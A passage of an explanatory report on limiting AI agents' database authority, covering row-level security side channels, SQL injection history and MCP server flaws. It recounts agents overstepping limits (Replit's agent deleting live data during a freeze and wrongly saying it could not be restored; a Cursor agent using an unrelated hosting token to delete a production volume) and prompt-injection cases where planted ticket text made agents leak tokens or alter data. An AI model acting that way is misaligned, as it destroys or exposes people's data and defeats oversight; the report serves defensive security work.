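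The researchers told PostgreSQL's developers about the attack in January 2026 and received a basic acknowledgement. When their paper went to press, they knew of no planned patch that would have required them to delay publication. For now, defence depends on the policies and indexes each administrator chooses.

### Errors, constraints and statistics

Error messages can leak hidden values when the engine evaluates a user's condition before the policy. The database tools company Redgate tested this in SQL Server, using a calculation that failed only if a hidden row held a particular value. Recovering 100 rows produced more than 156,000 errors. Redgate recommends alerts for these errors, since an administrator who counts them would notice that many. Microsoft's threat detection service raised no warning in the test. PostgreSQL's rule about leakproof operators is meant to prevent this leak, but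 it protects only rows behind a policy or a `security_barrier` view.

A program that checks queries before they reach the database does not necessarily prevent leaks. In *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, Boenisch, Munz and colleagues tested a privacy tool released by Uber that rewrote users' SQL and added noise to the answers. They still reconstructed millions of values perfectly by using errors and timing in the PostgreSQL database behind it. For another product, they built a defence that rewrites queries so that the dangerous optimizations either do not happen or reveal nothing.

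Duplicate-key errors can still reveal hidden rows, because a uniqueness constraint has to cover the rows in every region. KaiGai advises administrators to use a meaningless number as the unique key instead of anything confidential. An email address would be a poor choice.

The optimizer's statistics are a less obvious source of leaks. PostgreSQL samples the values in each column to estimate how many rows a query will match. Until a patch in May 2019, users could read sampled values from hidden rows by defining their own operators, according to Bytebase's *postgres row level security footguns*. PostgreSQL's *Release 14.19* tightened related checks in August 2025. The support agent could not have used the flaw patched in 2019 without the right to create operators.

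The optimizer may still use general figures, such as the number of distinct values in a column, whatever the user's privileges. These figures can affect the plan that EXPLAIN displays. With the ANALYZE option, EXPLAIN also runs the query and reports what happened at each step. In *Restrict EXPLAIN (ANALYZE) for RLS and security_barrier views*, Albe proposed letting only members of a privileged role use that option on queries that involve protected tables.

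### Side channels between containers and virtual machines

Containers and virtual machines have side channels too, because programs on the same computer share its processor, memory and disk. Espiritu and Cash list published leaks through shared processor caches, the timing of disk writes, and memory deduplication, in which the system keeps only one copy of identical pieces of memory. Such attacks typically assume low-level access to hardware the victim also uses. Some, including the one on memory deduplication, recover only a few bits a minute.

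ETH Zurich researchers found a processor leak that exposed 32 bytes a second, equal to three or four nine-digit numbers written as text. Espiritu and Cash recovered about 110 such numbers a second from PostgreSQL. The processor leak was more serious in one way, because it could expose secrets that were never in a table, while the database leak is limited to columns the user may query.

Operators can avoid most hardware leaks by giving the agent its own computer. They can't separate customers this way with row-level security, because its purpose is to keep different customers' rows in one table. Putting the agent in a container doesn't hide query timings either. An agent that can only send SQL has little control over the instructions the processor executes, so it would probably find hardware leaks harder to exploit than an agent that runs its own code. But a separate database in its own virtual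 machine is a stronger boundary between customers' records than a policy on a shared table.

### Queries at machine speed

Both research teams used ordinary scripts, not AI agents. An agent won't leak data this way by mistake, because somebody has to decide to measure the timings and interpret them. The danger comes from people who can influence what the agent does.

Espiritu and Cash say their attacks work best for users who can send any SQL. Website users, such as the shop's customers, can usually trigger only a few fixed queries, which limits what they can time. But if the agent follows instructions that a customer planted in a ticket, that customer may in effect be able to send any SQL. The customer would still need the agent to pass the results back, and the person who checks the agent's drafts would have to let them through.

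An agent's speed depends on what it can run. If the model had to write each query itself, at one every two seconds, 14.3 million queries would take about 11 months. An agent could instead write a short program that sends thousands of queries a second if it has a shell, or if its account can run short programs inside PostgreSQL, which is another reason to revoke that default permission. But when Espiritu and Cash used 16 connections at once, the extra load made their timings so imprecise that they found only 8 percent of the identity numbers.

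The program that provides the SQL tool could limit how many queries the agent sends. The table below applies possible limits to the record-matching stage, which needed an average of 143 queries per record. It assumes that the timings would be equally accurate when queries are sent more slowly.

| Query limit | Time for 100,000 records | Time for one record |
|---|---|---|
| None (about 3,300 a second in the experiment) | 1.2 hours | 0.04 seconds |
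| 10 a second | 17 days | 14 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | 39 years | Within one day's allowance |

A query limit therefore protects the table as a whole much better than it protects any one person. Espiritu and Cash make the same point about attackers who already know whom they are looking for. A strict limit would still be worthwhile for the support agent, since it should need only a few dozen queries per ticket. The limit would also make unusual activity easier to spot in the logs.

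Giving each customer a separate database or index removes this leak entirely because a search never touches another customer's rows. Maintaining them and keeping shared information up to date takes more work, which row-level security was supposed to avoid. A hospital should probably do that work, because even being a patient at a particular clinic can be sensitive. For the shop's tickets, indexes that begin with the region and a daily query limit are probably enough.

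## What the history of SQL injection teaches

If a customer plants an instruction in a support ticket, the shop's agent may send the database a command the customer chose. Attackers have done something similar to websites since the 1990s through SQL injection, in which they type text into a form and the website's program sends it to the database as part of a command. SQL injection has had a dependable fix for over two decades. That fix mostly doesn't work for an agent that writes its own queries, but the lesson about privileges from SQL injection still applies.

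### How input became part of a command

*Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers, published the first public description of SQL injection in December 1998. Its author, Jeff Forristal, explained how visitors to some websites could add their own commands to the queries the sites sent to Microsoft's SQL Server. He had told Microsoft, which did not consider it a problem.

Web programs of the time usually built a statement by joining pieces of text. If the shop's website finds customers by surname, its program might contain this line:

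```
query = "SELECT id FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + typed + "'"
```

The single quotation marks mark where the surname begins and ends. A customer named O'Brien would break the search by accident, because the engine would treat the apostrophe as the closing mark and try to parse the rest of the name as SQL. An attacker can do this on purpose, with text that the engine parses as an extra condition or command. Both are possible because the engine receives a single string, with nothing to indicate which characters the programmer wrote.

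At first, many programmers cleaned the input, for example by marking each apostrophe as ordinary text. This works only if they deal with every special character in every place where input enters a statement. A parameterized query avoids the problem. The program sends the statement with a placeholder where the surname should go:

`SELECT id FROM customers WHERE surname = $1`

With a placeholder, the engine parses only the programmer's text, *q*, to determine what the statement does. The program sends the visitor's surname, *v*, separately, and the engine uses it only as a value to compare. The engine therefore computes parse(*q*), which is the same for every *v*. If the program instead joins the two, the engine computes parse(*q* + *v*), and *v* can change the structure of the statement.

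A placeholder can only stand for a value. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program can't pass the column's name as a parameter and should pick it from a fixed list. Some programmers insert the visitor's text directly into the query instead, so a program that uses parameters almost everywhere can still be vulnerable to SQL injection.

### Why the flaw outlived its fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and he writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

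SQL injection rose from third place to second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking of types of programming error. The ranking draws on 39,080 recorded flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). GCVE's *CWE-89*, a catalogue page for SQL injection, lists more than 28,000 flaws of this type.

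Both accounts can be right. The catalogues mainly cover published software, counting obscure programs as much as popular ones, and omit most websites that companies build for themselves. Attackers also use few of the listed flaws. Only four of the SQL injection flaws behind the 2025 ranking were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. MITRE (2025) does not include SQL injection in its top ten flaw types by known exploitation, and suggests that differences between the two rankings may partly reflect how easily code scanners find a flaw.

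One exploited flaw can still do widespread harm. In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection against MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program from Progress Software. Progress issued patches for three critical flaws between May 31 and June 15. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people affected.

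The breach prompted the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and the FBI to issue a joint alert in March 2024 urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection, which the industry had known how to prevent for two decades. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* adds that customers should ask their suppliers whether they have reviewed their code for these flaws, which security specialists were calling "unforgivable" as early as 2007.

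Ignorance therefore can't be the main reason that the flaw persists. An editor's note in SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) calls SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability and blames companies that put shipping quickly ahead of secure design. CISA reached a similar view in an August 2026 review. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent of the flaws in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019, and that CISA attributes this to organizational culture.

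Another, more mechanical reason is that a parameterized query protects only the statement in which a programmer uses it, so an attacker needs only one statement where somebody forgot. Protection improved when web development tools began to use parameters by default.

### One account behind every page

An injected command runs under the website's database account, so that account's privileges largely determine the damage. David C writes that an innocent-looking field on a web page can let an attacker extract or modify the entire database, or even run code as the database server. An attacker shouldn't be able to do any of these things through an account that can only read a list of products, unless the database engine has a flaw.

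Few websites used accounts that narrow. Opening a database connection takes time, so a website keeps several open and shares them among its visitors, and it is simplest to open them all under one account. In 2011 Felt, Finifter and colleagues wrote that applications typically gave all their code complete access to the database, a practice they built a system called Diesel to change. This was their expert judgment and was not based on a survey. In 2026 Oracle describes the same habit of sharing one powerful account.

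The cost is easy to state. Let *A*<sub>f</sub> be the privileges that feature *f* of the website needs. A shared account must hold

*A* = ⋃<sub>f</sub> *A*<sub>f</sub>

and a flaw in any feature exposes all of *A*. If each feature had its own account, a flaw in *f* would expose only *A*<sub>f</sub>. In the shop, a flaw in the product search would reveal card numbers under the first arrangement and the list of products under the second. Diesel enforced a similar division by intercepting each module's queries, and its designers tried it on three widely used programs, including WordPress.

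The old habit of connecting to a database through an overprivileged account has also turned up in programs built on language models. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example of a chatbot that answers questions from a PostgreSQL database. The chatbot logs in as `postgres`, the usual name of PostgreSQL's superuser, so grants and row-level policies don't limit anyone who can influence its queries.

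Real breaches that narrow grants limited are much harder to find than ones that broad grants made worse. Attacks that achieve little rarely make the news, and reports of successful breaches seldom list the database account's privileges. The 2015 breach at TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, shows that access restrictions depend on sound database software. The UK's data protection regulator found that an attacker had used SQL injection on old web pages to take the personal data of 156,959 customers. A bug in the outdated database software let the attacker bypass its access restrictions, although a fix was available.

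Narrower database grants might have done little to protect MOVEit. Cl0p used the SQL injection flaw to install a program on the web server, and that program collected files through the application. MOVEit was built to store and transfer those files, so the application needed access to much of what Cl0p took. Least privilege helps most when the vulnerable feature, such as a product search, needs much less access than the whole application.

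### An agent has no fixed query to protect

A parameterized query is safe because a programmer wrote *q* before any visitor arrived. The support agent writes *q* as it works. Let *p* be the operator's instructions, *u* the request, *d* everything else the agent has read, and *M* the model. The agent's query is then

*q* = *M*(*p*, *u*, *d*)

and text planted in *d* can change *q* itself. The agent could still write its queries with placeholders, which would prevent trouble with names like O'Brien. But an attacker who had already influenced the query would have no need to break out of a placeholder.

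David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, and parameters enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions or mark outside text as data, and Microsoft has found that marking makes attacks harder. In his view, however, these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

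He therefore prefers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting Hardy's term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. Prompt injection could be worse than SQL injection because it may have no full remedy and because companies are building models into most of their applications. They built websites on SQL in much the same way before they had learned to protect them, and he fears a similar wave of breaches.

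He advises operators to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do, using safeguards that don't rely on a model. He distrusts filters that look for known malicious phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

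David C also passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. If *A*<sub>r</sub> is what the agent's role allows, and the agent has read text from people 1 to *n* with privileges *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>, it may use only

*A*<sub>r</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *A*<sub>n</sub>

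The shop would find this strict. Customers cannot refund their own orders, so an agent that had read a customer's ticket could no longer call `refund_north` and would have to propose the refund to a member of staff. An agent that had read tickets from two customers, to see whether they had the same problem, could not open either customer's orders. The restriction on refunds seems worth adopting, at least for larger sums. Blocking access to orders after the agent compares tickets would prevent much of the work the shop wants it to do, and a person already checks the drafts that might reveal one customer's details to another.

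*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight classic web flaws, including SQL injection, that attackers can reach through a language model. It concludes that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to another component, which accepts the model's output without checking it, rather than creating the flaw itself. On this view, many of the old fixes still work if developers apply them in the component that receives the output. For example, a web page should display a model's answer as plain text and never run it as code.

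Web security does have something to offer here, but this weakens David C's case less than it might seem to. A web page can treat every answer as text because it only needs to display it, whereas a database has to execute the SQL an agent sends. The remaining option is to restrict what the agent's account can do, which David C also recommends.

Developers can recover part of the old separation between instructions and data. In a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, cited by David C, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and can only return values for the plan to use. This closely resembles a parameterized query, with the plan as the query *q* and the outside text as the value *v*. The design works well when an employee asks for a summary of some emails. In customer support, the customer's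 ticket is both the request and the untrusted text, so the shop would have to write the plan itself, for example to look up that customer's orders and draft a reply. The agent would then handle routine tickets safely but struggle with unusual ones.

### Four defences against the same attacks

Pedro and colleagues compared several ways to stop harmful queries. They built a job advertisement website whose chatbot used LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. When a user typed a question, the model turned it into SQL, which LangChain ran on PostgreSQL 14 under an account that could do anything to any table. One version of the chatbot ran a single query for each question, while the other, an agent, could run several.

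They then tried seven kinds of attack, 30 times each, with GPT-3.5 as the model. When its instructions contained no restrictions, the chatbot deleted tables, changed records and revealed other users' details whenever they asked. They added instructions that forbade it to change data or read other people's, and got around both in every run. For the last two attacks, they put the harmful text in a job advertisement, which the chatbot read while answering another user's ordinary question. One of these attacks made the chatbot give a false answer in every run of the single-query version and in 60 percent of runs of the agent version. The other made the agent change a user's email address.

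GPT-4 was the hardest of the seven models to manipulate, but every attack except the last succeeded on it. Two of the four open models were too unreliable to run as agents.

Pedro and colleagues switched to a copy of an online bookshop, with about 212,000 books and two million reviews, to test four defences. The first gave the chatbot a read-only database account, while the rest of the website kept its full-access account. The second rewrote each query to cover only the current user's rows. The third had another model check query results for planted instructions before the chatbot saw them. The fourth loaded the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so the chatbot didn't need to query for it. The table shows which attacks each defence stopped.

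| Attack | Read-only account | Query rewriting | Second model | Preloaded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read other users' records | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change data despite a ban in the prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read other users' data despite a ban in the prompt | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plant text that causes a false answer | No | No | Yes | No |
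| Plant text that causes a change to a record | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The read-only account stopped every attack that changed data and added almost no delay. Rewriting each query took about 2 milliseconds. The second model added about 0.4 seconds to each question, which made answers 8 to 20 percent slower. Pedro and colleagues call this model only a partial defence because an attacker could try to deceive it too.

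They write that permissions apply only to whole tables, but PostgreSQL also has column grants and, since 2016, row-level security. Their Python rewriter replaces a table with a subquery for the current user's rows, and a row-level policy does much the same inside the database engine. With such policies, the database alone should be able to stop six of the seven attacks. Each user would need a separate role, or the website would have to identify the user in some other way that the model could not alter.

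The remaining attack is a false answer, which no database grant can prevent. The chatbot misled the person who asked after reading an advertisement it was permitted to read, and it wrote nothing to the database.

All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models. In a 2026 experiment, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian still found large differences between seven models when they tested whether an attacker could get an agent to send web requests to addresses the attacker chose. The result for the read-only account is much less dated because it doesn't depend on the model.

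### Asking a model to read the grants

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that can write SQL can also judge whether a user may run it. They used Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of databases and questions. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read very little, and wrote the permissions as PostgreSQL grants. An ordinary program then worked out the correct decision for about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

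The study compared three designs. In the simplest, a model received the question and the grants and either wrote a query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the grants. The third used models trained on examples of correct decisions. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

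Their main score combines precision *P*, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall *R*, the share of forbidden requests that the model refused:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect judge scores 1. On Spider, single models without worked examples scored between 0.60 and 0.83, and adding a second model to check the query raised this to about 0.88. The best trained model reached 0.93 on Spider, which had supplied its training examples, but only 0.66 on BIRD. The scores also fell as the list of grants grew longer:

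| Average length of the grants | One model | Second model checks | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 characters | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 22,700 characters | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Klisura and colleagues also report that with the longest lists, the checking model wrongly permitted 33 percent of forbidden queries and the trained model 40 percent. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 97 percent recall they report elsewhere for the same checking model, which would mean it refused all but 3 percent of forbidden queries. The finding that performance declines with longer lists is more reliable, since it appears in all three designs.

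Some of the mistakes would matter in practice. One model allowed a user with no access to the salary column to query average salaries. Smaller models sometimes began their reply with a refusal and then wrote the forbidden query anyway, so a program that ran any SQL in the reply would have executed it. The questions were also ordinary, and an attacker trying to deceive the judge would presumably succeed more often.

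Klisura and colleagues wanted to know whether models themselves could respect permissions, so their study did not include the database engine as a fourth judge. For someone deciding how to contain an agent, though, the comparison between the models and the engine matters most. PostgreSQL can enforce the same grants directly, and neither a long list of grants nor a persuasive question changes the result. Newer models would surely score higher, but an operator would still have to measure how often they were wrong.

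A model that can interpret its grants correctly could still be useful before a query reaches the engine. If a question needs card data, the support agent might tell the customer so instead of sending a query that PostgreSQL will reject. It might also find a query that answers the question just as well using only permitted columns. The engine can't do either, because it receives only the query. If the model is wrong, the customer gets a poor answer or a needless refusal, but PostgreSQL still blocks access to the card numbers.

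## How deployed agents are connected, and what has gone wrong

PostgreSQL enforces narrow grants on an agent only if somebody writes them. Many agents reach a database through an MCP server, a program that offers them tools, such as one that lists the tables and another that runs a query. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server logs in to the database with a password from its own settings, so the database applies that account's privileges to everything the agent requests.

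The documentation for these servers often specifies far more database authority than the code uses. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,862 MCP servers from two public collections, found 272 that use SQL databases, and obtained the code of 254. For 207 of those (81.5 percent), the documentation specified more authority than the code appeared to need. For 47, it specified full administrative rights, although the code for 31 of them contained only statements that read or add rows. One server's documentation recommended a superuser account for a program that reads three tables of information about the database itself.

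The researchers also found database credentials written into the code of 46 servers, or 18.1 percent. They counted 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which combine a database's address with a login. They excluded placeholders and examples that could not work.

### What the survey could measure

Ma and colleagues sorted authority into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which covers changes to tables and roles. For each server, they compared the highest level requested in the setup instructions with the highest level they could find in the code. If the instructions requested permission to change data but the code contained only SELECT statements, they counted the request as excessive.

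Reading source code misses SQL statements generated at run time. An MCP server with a general query tool contains little SQL of its own because the model writes it later, and the code doesn't show whether the operator wants the model to change data. Some of the 207 servers may therefore need more authority than their code shows.

The three levels can also hide excess permissions. A server that reads one table but requests permission to read all of them counts as well matched, because both are read access. By this measure, an account that can read every customer's card number has no broader access than one that can read only northern tickets.

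The survey also counts published projects, not how people use them. Only 123 of the 254 servers worked when the researchers tried them. The rest had incomplete code or missing components, or depended on outside logins or specialised systems. Many of these projects probably have few users, and an experienced administrator may ignore the setup instructions. The figures are a better guide to the setup a newcomer will get by following the instructions.

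Sharing one account between servers makes the problem worse. Suppose the shop ran one MCP server for customer support and another for database maintenance, and gave both the password of `shop_owner`. The engine would treat both as the same role, so the support server could drop a table even though only the maintenance server ever needs to.

### A ceiling for each process

The obvious remedy is to give each server its own account with narrow permissions, which Ma and colleagues call a strong baseline. But the people who write the server, install it and run the database must then cooperate, and many servers accept whatever connection string the operator already has. Ma and colleagues' system, MAP, leaves the shared account in place and adds a limit outside both the MCP server and the database.

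An administrator gives each server process *p* a ceiling *P*(*p*), which is one of the three levels. MAP works out the level *C*(*m*) of each statement *m* that the process sends, and lets the statement through only if

*C*(*m*) ≤ *P*(*p*)

where reading is the lowest level and administration the highest. The check runs inside the Linux kernel, at the point where a process hands over a message for sending. The kernel knows which process that is, whereas the database sees only the shared account. MAP checks whether the process has a ceiling and whether the message is going to a database. It then finds the SQL in the message and classifies it by its first keyword, treating any keyword it doesn't recognise as administration. If the statement is above the ceiling, the sending fails and the database never receives it. Statements that pass still have to satisfy the database's own permissions.

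In the researchers' demonstration, planted text led a reporting server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, which its account's administrative rights allowed. Under a ceiling that permitted only reads, the deletion failed and the server's normal report still worked. The researchers then ran MAP with the 123 working servers. Legitimate operations continued, and MAP blocked operations above the ceiling even when a server had logged in as the database's root user.

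MAP slowed most queries only slightly, adding 28 microseconds on average, or 4.4 percent, but it added 725 microseconds at the 99th percentile of latency. Median throughput fell by 13.6 percent, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second. Neither change would noticeably slow a support agent that sends a few dozen queries per ticket.

It is less clear how well MAP would resist a determined attacker. It classified all 2,000 statements in the main test correctly, but these were ordinary statements with variations in spacing and capital letters. The prototype also forwards messages in formats it does not support, so only the database's permissions restrict them. Of the 33 working servers that requested full rights, 11 contained administrative operations, so the researchers gave them MAP's highest ceiling, which blocks nothing.

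MAP's design assumes that the MCP server and the database run on the same machine, which customers of a hosted database service usually can't arrange. A ceiling also doesn't limit which rows or tables a permitted read can reach, so a support agent with a read ceiling could still read every card number if its account allowed it. The shop's refund function would also count as a read, because the agent calls it with SELECT, so only the grant on the function would control who can use it. MAP is therefore a useful backstop where several programs have to share an account, but an operator who can create a separate role gets finer control from ordinary grants.

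### Development work on live data

The survey shows that broad authority is common but does not measure any resulting harm. Evidence of harm comes from individual cases, and the important difference between them is whether the harmful action went through the database engine.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds applications from customers' descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. SaaStr writes that Lemkin's side had given eleven warnings in capital letters. In its view, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the live database during development. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

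The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the database did not enforce it. If the agent had connected through an account with only the SELECT privilege on the live tables, PostgreSQL or any similar engine would have refused the deletion. Revoking privileges from the agent's usual account might not have been enough, because an agent that builds an application often owns its tables and could grant the privileges back to itself.

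Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. The company also improved its recovery system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read production data through a replica (a copy kept up to date with the live database) but cannot change the data.

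This prevents a direct repeat, but the agent's work can still affect live tables. When a customer publishes an application, Replit applies any structural changes in the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. The customer has to choose to publish, but may not realise that the update includes a deletion the agent made days earlier.

A similar accident happened on July 28, 2026, to a developer reworking a personal website that compares software tools. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database at Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure and content by itself.

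The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties and rebuilds a disposable database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about tools along with the site's users, reviews and ratings. Two tables were missing afterwards because Prisma rebuilt the database from old files that did not include them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The published accounts seem to be based on the developer's own Reddit post.

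Narrower permissions would have prevented this loss. Prisma could not have dropped the tables through an ordinary account that could edit every row but owned neither the tables nor their schema. The developer couldn't have just switched to such an account, because repairing a table's structure also requires ownership. The agent needed to own the tables in a test copy and have, at most, read access to the live ones. The live database would then have rejected Prisma's commands even if the agent had still mixed up the two addresses.

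### Deletion through the hosting account

In April 2026, an AI agent destroyed production data at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, without using SQL. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files.

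To do so, the agent searched for a credential and found a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at their counters and no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

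Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the deleted data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Railway keeps additional backups at another site in case of disaster.

Accounts differ on which credential the agent used and how it deleted the data. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and deleted the database before looking for the backups. The founder and the hosting company both describe a Railway token and a single deletion request. Their agreement is convincing because they were the two parties involved and disagreed about who was at fault. Smith based the article on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells credential management, and suggests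 that the company's product would have flagged the AWS key.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says users cannot limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a token can cover an entire account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can cover a single environment. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's pages did not make the right choice obvious.

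Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have prevented the database's deletion. Except for a system meant for outside applications, the options he lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's volume.

Database grants could not have prevented this loss, because the request went to Railway's control system, which removed the disk under the database engine. An agent without any database account could have sent the same request. The DataTalks.Club deletion also happened during infrastructure work. For harm of this kind, a container is the better boundary. If Cursor had run in a container that held only the files for its task, it would not have found the token, and a network rule that blocked Railway's control system would have made the token useless.

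Railway has since changed its API, the interface through which programs send it requests, so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. The delay is probably a more dependable fix than better tokens because it still helps when somebody chooses the wrong token. A customer of any host can get similar protection by keeping a backup under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach.

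### An account exempt from the row rules

A leak can be harder to notice than a deleted database because it can leave every table intact. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a leak with Supabase's MCP server, which Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for the agent. A developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor's agent connects as `service_role`, a Supabase role that row-level security does not restrict. It reads the ticket, follows the instructions and copies a private table of access tokens into a new message on that ticket, where the attacker can read them.

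The agent had much more authority than its task needed. According to Pomerium, which sells access-control software, customers in the demonstration could create only their own tickets and messages, and human support staff used a role that could see and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. If the agent had used the support role, the database engine would have blocked it from reading the tokens, whatever instructions the ticket contained.

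Even with the support role, a planted instruction could have led the agent to copy one customer's message into another's ticket, because staff have to read tickets from many customers. The shop's agent has the same weakness.

Supabase's documentation recommended a read-only mode at the time. Willison notes that this would have blocked the route used in the demonstration, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. But Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) warns that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode, because an agent can still reveal what it reads. The company had also tried adding warnings to query results and using language models to detect dangerous text, which reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. This advice is meant for developers who work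 alone, without a security team to limit the permissions of the agent's account.

According to Supabase, no customer had reported a leak through an MCP server by September 2025. The company also disputes that its server bypasses row-level security, which it says remains "fully enforced". That is technically correct, because PostgreSQL exempts some roles from row-level security by design and the agent was using one of them. An auditor who read every policy on the private table but didn't check the agent's role could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the agent could read the whole table.

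### Read-only modes outside the database

Several MCP servers offer a read-only mode that the server itself tries to enforce. Anthropic published a PostgreSQL server as a reference for other developers. It let an agent look at the tables and answer questions about the data, and it connected with a database account that the operator supplied. For each request, the server started a read-only transaction, ran the agent's SQL and rolled the transaction back.

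Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why this failed. The server accepted several statements in one request, so a request could end the read-only transaction and then change data. In a test, the researchers deleted every table, and they describe how a chatbot's user could have caused this with an ordinary-looking message. They do not report any real attack. The fixed server sends the request in a form that can hold only one statement and closes the connection afterwards.

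The fix was slow to reach users. Someone reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fix within a day of receiving a patch from Datadog. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the project on May 29, 2025, but did not update the downloadable package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

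Even without a software update, an account with only SELECT permission would have protected all of those users from unauthorised changes. It would not have prevented a smaller problem, which arose because the server reused its connections. One person's request could change a session setting, such as the query time limit, and cause other people's queries to fail. Closing the connection after each request solves this.

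Amazon made a similar mistake in its own PostgreSQL server, whose read-only mode checked each statement against a list of forbidden inputs. The list was incomplete, and according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), planted text could make the server change data. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a more serious flaw that could let an attacker run operating system commands on the database's host machine. The attack worked only if the server's account was a superuser or belonged to `pg_execute_server_program`, the group that may start programs on that machine.

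This is the clearest published evidence that narrow accounts limit damage. If two operators ran the same flawed version of the MCP server, an attacker could take control of one's database machine but not the other's, purely because their database accounts had different privileges. AWS released version 1.1.7 to fix both flaws, and calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control". It also recommends making transactions read-only by default for that role, though an agent that writes its own SQL could switch this setting off.

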